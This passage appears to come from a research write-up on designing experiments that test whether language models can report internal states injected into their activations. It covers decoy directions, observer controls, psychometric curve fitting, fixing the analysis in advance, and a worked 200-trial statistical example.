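Forcing a choice among four options removes the advantage of a tendency to say yes, and guessing scores 25% on average. The labels should be neutral and in shuffled order, because injecting sadness may favour the word "sad", but there is no obvious reason it would favour "C". The breathing task that Courtin and colleagues analyse is a good human precedent. People take two breaths through a tube, a motor squeezes the tube during one of them, and they say which breath was harder. This is closer to an injection test than most heartbeat tasks, because the experimenter creates the change.

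Forced choice can't show whether the model would have noticed anything without being told there was something to find, so the researcher needs separate yes-or-no trials. A comment on the causal bypassing post suggests telling the model that injected thoughts will be about one concept, then injecting another. If a model says yes only because that lets it talk about the injected concept, the mismatch should make it less likely to say yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked control questions whose answer is obviously yes. If injection only made answers more random, the model would say yes to these less often.

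The researcher should inject nothing on some trials. In the yes-or-no version, these trials measure false alarms, as saline trials do in the drug studies, and Macar and colleagues credit a model with detection only if its hit rate exceeds its false alarm rate. In the four-choice version, they show whether the model prefers certain labels by default. Zou and colleagues used trials without injection to choose sets of words for which the models' preferences were balanced. But these trials can't be used to test whether the model detects sadness or just a disturbance, because nothing is injected.

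A researcher can use decoys to test whether a model recognizes sadness or only notices that a sentence has been disturbed. The researcher injects sadness into one sentence and other directions, such as fear, into the other three, then asks the model which sentence has the sadness. A model that can only detect a disturbance might score 100% without decoys, but with them it would have to guess and would score about 25%.

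The decoys must disturb the model about as much as the sadness does. Otherwise, the model could find the sad sentence by the size of the disturbance. Matching the effects is hard: Ferrara's random directions came within about 1% of the intended effect for Qwen 7B, but for Mistral 7B they had about 40% more effect than his main intervention.

Even well-matched decoys can't show that the model is reporting its own state, because the injection may make one sentence seem sadder to read. To check this, the researcher can ask the injected model the same question about another model that has received no injection. If the answers are the same, the injection probably affects more than the model's reports about itself. The two questions should match in length and form, since Lederman and Mahowald once mistook the effect of a longer prompt for evidence of direct access. Matching answers wouldn't prove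 that the model lacks access to its own state. It might detect that state and assume the other model shares it, as someone who feels hot may assume that everyone else in the room is hot too.

The researcher should also give the text to an observer, such as a fresh copy of the model without the injection. In the injection trials, the observer should be right about 25% of the time. A higher score would mean the test has a mistake, such as a program that puts the sadness in the last sentence too often. With natural states, the observer's score measures how well the state can be guessed from the text. A weak observer will make the model look better than it is, so the researcher should try several. Even a good observer can't show whether the model relied on the text.

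### Checking the ground truth

With natural states, the researcher should read the probe before asking the question, because a question like "Are you sad?" contains the word "sad", which might raise the reading by itself. In a language model, each position in the text takes in information only from earlier positions, so a reading from the end of the conversation doesn't depend on the question that follows. But the state may change by the time the model answers, so a second reading at that point is useful.

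An injection that continues during the question may also change how the model interprets the question. The researcher can stop the injection before asking, as Ferrara did in some of his trials, but the model must then report a state that the injection no longer maintains.

The researcher should also try several layers and several probes. Paul failed the two-choice heartbeat task because the tones came at the wrong times for him, and a model could fail because the researcher looked for sadness at the wrong layer or with a poor probe. Trying more combinations reduces this risk but increases the risk of a lucky success. Ten layers and three probes give 30 combinations. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

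1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer and strength with one set of words and testing the models on another. But extra probes don't help if they all share a flaw, such as responding to the style of sad writing.

### Varying strength and collecting confidence

A single injection strength may be too weak to notice or so strong that it garbles the answer. The researcher should therefore try a range of strengths and fit a psychometric function to the results. Courtin and colleagues use a suitable curve for the breathing task, in which guessing gives 50%. With four options it becomes

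P(correct) = 0.25 + (0.75 − λ) × (1 − exp[−(*x*/α)^β])

where *x* is the injection strength and λ is the share of errors that remain however strong the signal is. The threshold α is the strength at which the model is right about 72% of the time if λ is zero. The slope parameter β affects how steeply accuracy rises, but the researcher needs both α and β to work out how wide a range of strengths the rise covers. With α = 4, β = 2 and λ = 0, the curve gives these results:

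| Strength, in natural standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 30% | 42% | 72% | 99% |

This model would be nearly perfect with strong injections but little better than chance with ordinary-sized changes. A researcher who tested it only at a strength of 8 would greatly overestimate what it can report in normal use. The curve can only rise, so it won't fit strengths at which the model starts to produce nonsense.

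Fitting a curve doesn't show what the model is responding to, because a stronger injection also causes more general disturbance. Ferrara therefore recommends looking closely at very weak injections. If a model can still report an injection that has no measurable effect on its word predictions, it can't be doing so by noticing that its output has gone wrong.

The researcher should also measure confidence, either by asking for a rating or by recording the probability of each label. Confidence can reveal a signal too weak to change the chosen answer, as it did for one of Ferrara's models. But confidence that matches accuracy doesn't prove self-monitoring, because, as Singh and colleagues note, the match can come from the evidence for the answer alone. For example, when a road sign is close, you are more likely to read it correctly and more confident in your reading, without having to examine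 how well you are seeing.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before starting, the researcher should write down the number of trials, the main strength and layer, how to handle unreadable answers, and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise they could stop when the results look good or choose the most favorable analysis afterwards. In one of Ferrara's experiments, someone who stopped after 68 pairs of trials might have reported a discovery, because Mistral 7B's d′ was 0.54. After 74 pairs it was 0.37, and in a larger experiment with 3,646 pairs it was 0.02.

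The choice of which data to exclude also affects the results. Lederman and Mahowald excluded injection strengths at which Llama's detection rate stayed below 25% at every layer. That makes sense for studying how detection works, but it raises the average detection rate. Courtin and colleagues excluded 48 of 315 people from the breathing data because unusually low accuracy made them suspect faulty equipment. Some of those people may just have been bad at the task. A rule based on the equipment's own readings would avoid this problem.

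A test planned in advance can still be badly designed. For one check, Ferrara retrained his probes on randomly shuffled labels and required every result to fall within 10 percentage points of chance. Each additional shuffle made it more likely that at least one result would fall outside that range, so a more thorough check was harder to pass. Ferrara reported that the check failed, then compared the real probes with the full range of shuffled results, which was the right comparison.

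### A worked example with 200 trials

Suppose the researcher runs 200 trials with decoys, at a strength chosen beforehand. A model that guesses will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

The z score is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds 50.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | z | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
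| 60 | 30% | 1.6 | about 6% |
| 80 | 40% | 4.9 | less than 1 in 100,000 |

Sixty correct answers are weak evidence either way about whether the model can do the task. If its true accuracy were 30%, it would miss the usual 5% cut-off of 61 correct answers about half the time. The researcher would need more trials to find out.

Eighty correct answers out of 200 make it very unlikely that the model guessed every time, but they don't show that it is good at the task. If it knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). An accuracy of 40% gives *k* = 0.2, so the model may know the answer only one time in five. Its successes might also come from only a few sets of sentences. If there were ten sets with 20 trials each, a model that always found the sadness in two sets would get 40 right there and about 40 more by guessing in the other eight.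 The researcher should report the results for each set.

Now suppose the researcher tests natural states instead. They take four passages from each of 200 real conversations and ask the model which passage brought its state closest to sadness. The correct answer is the passage with the highest probe reading. The model again gets 80 right, but an observer who sees only the text gets 76.

The observer's z score is 4.2, so the text reveals a good deal about the right answers. The model got only four more trials right than the observer, which is very little evidence of privileged access. The evidence is strongest if the model was right on all 76 trials that the observer got right, plus four more. Even then, two equally good guessers who differed on four trials would have a one in 16 chance of all four going the model's way. If instead the model alone was right on 30 trials and the observer alone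 on 26, the z score for the difference would be only 4/√56, or about 0.5.

Even 200 correct answers in the injection version could come from a fixed link between the sadness direction and the right label, so the researcher would still have to trace the circuit.
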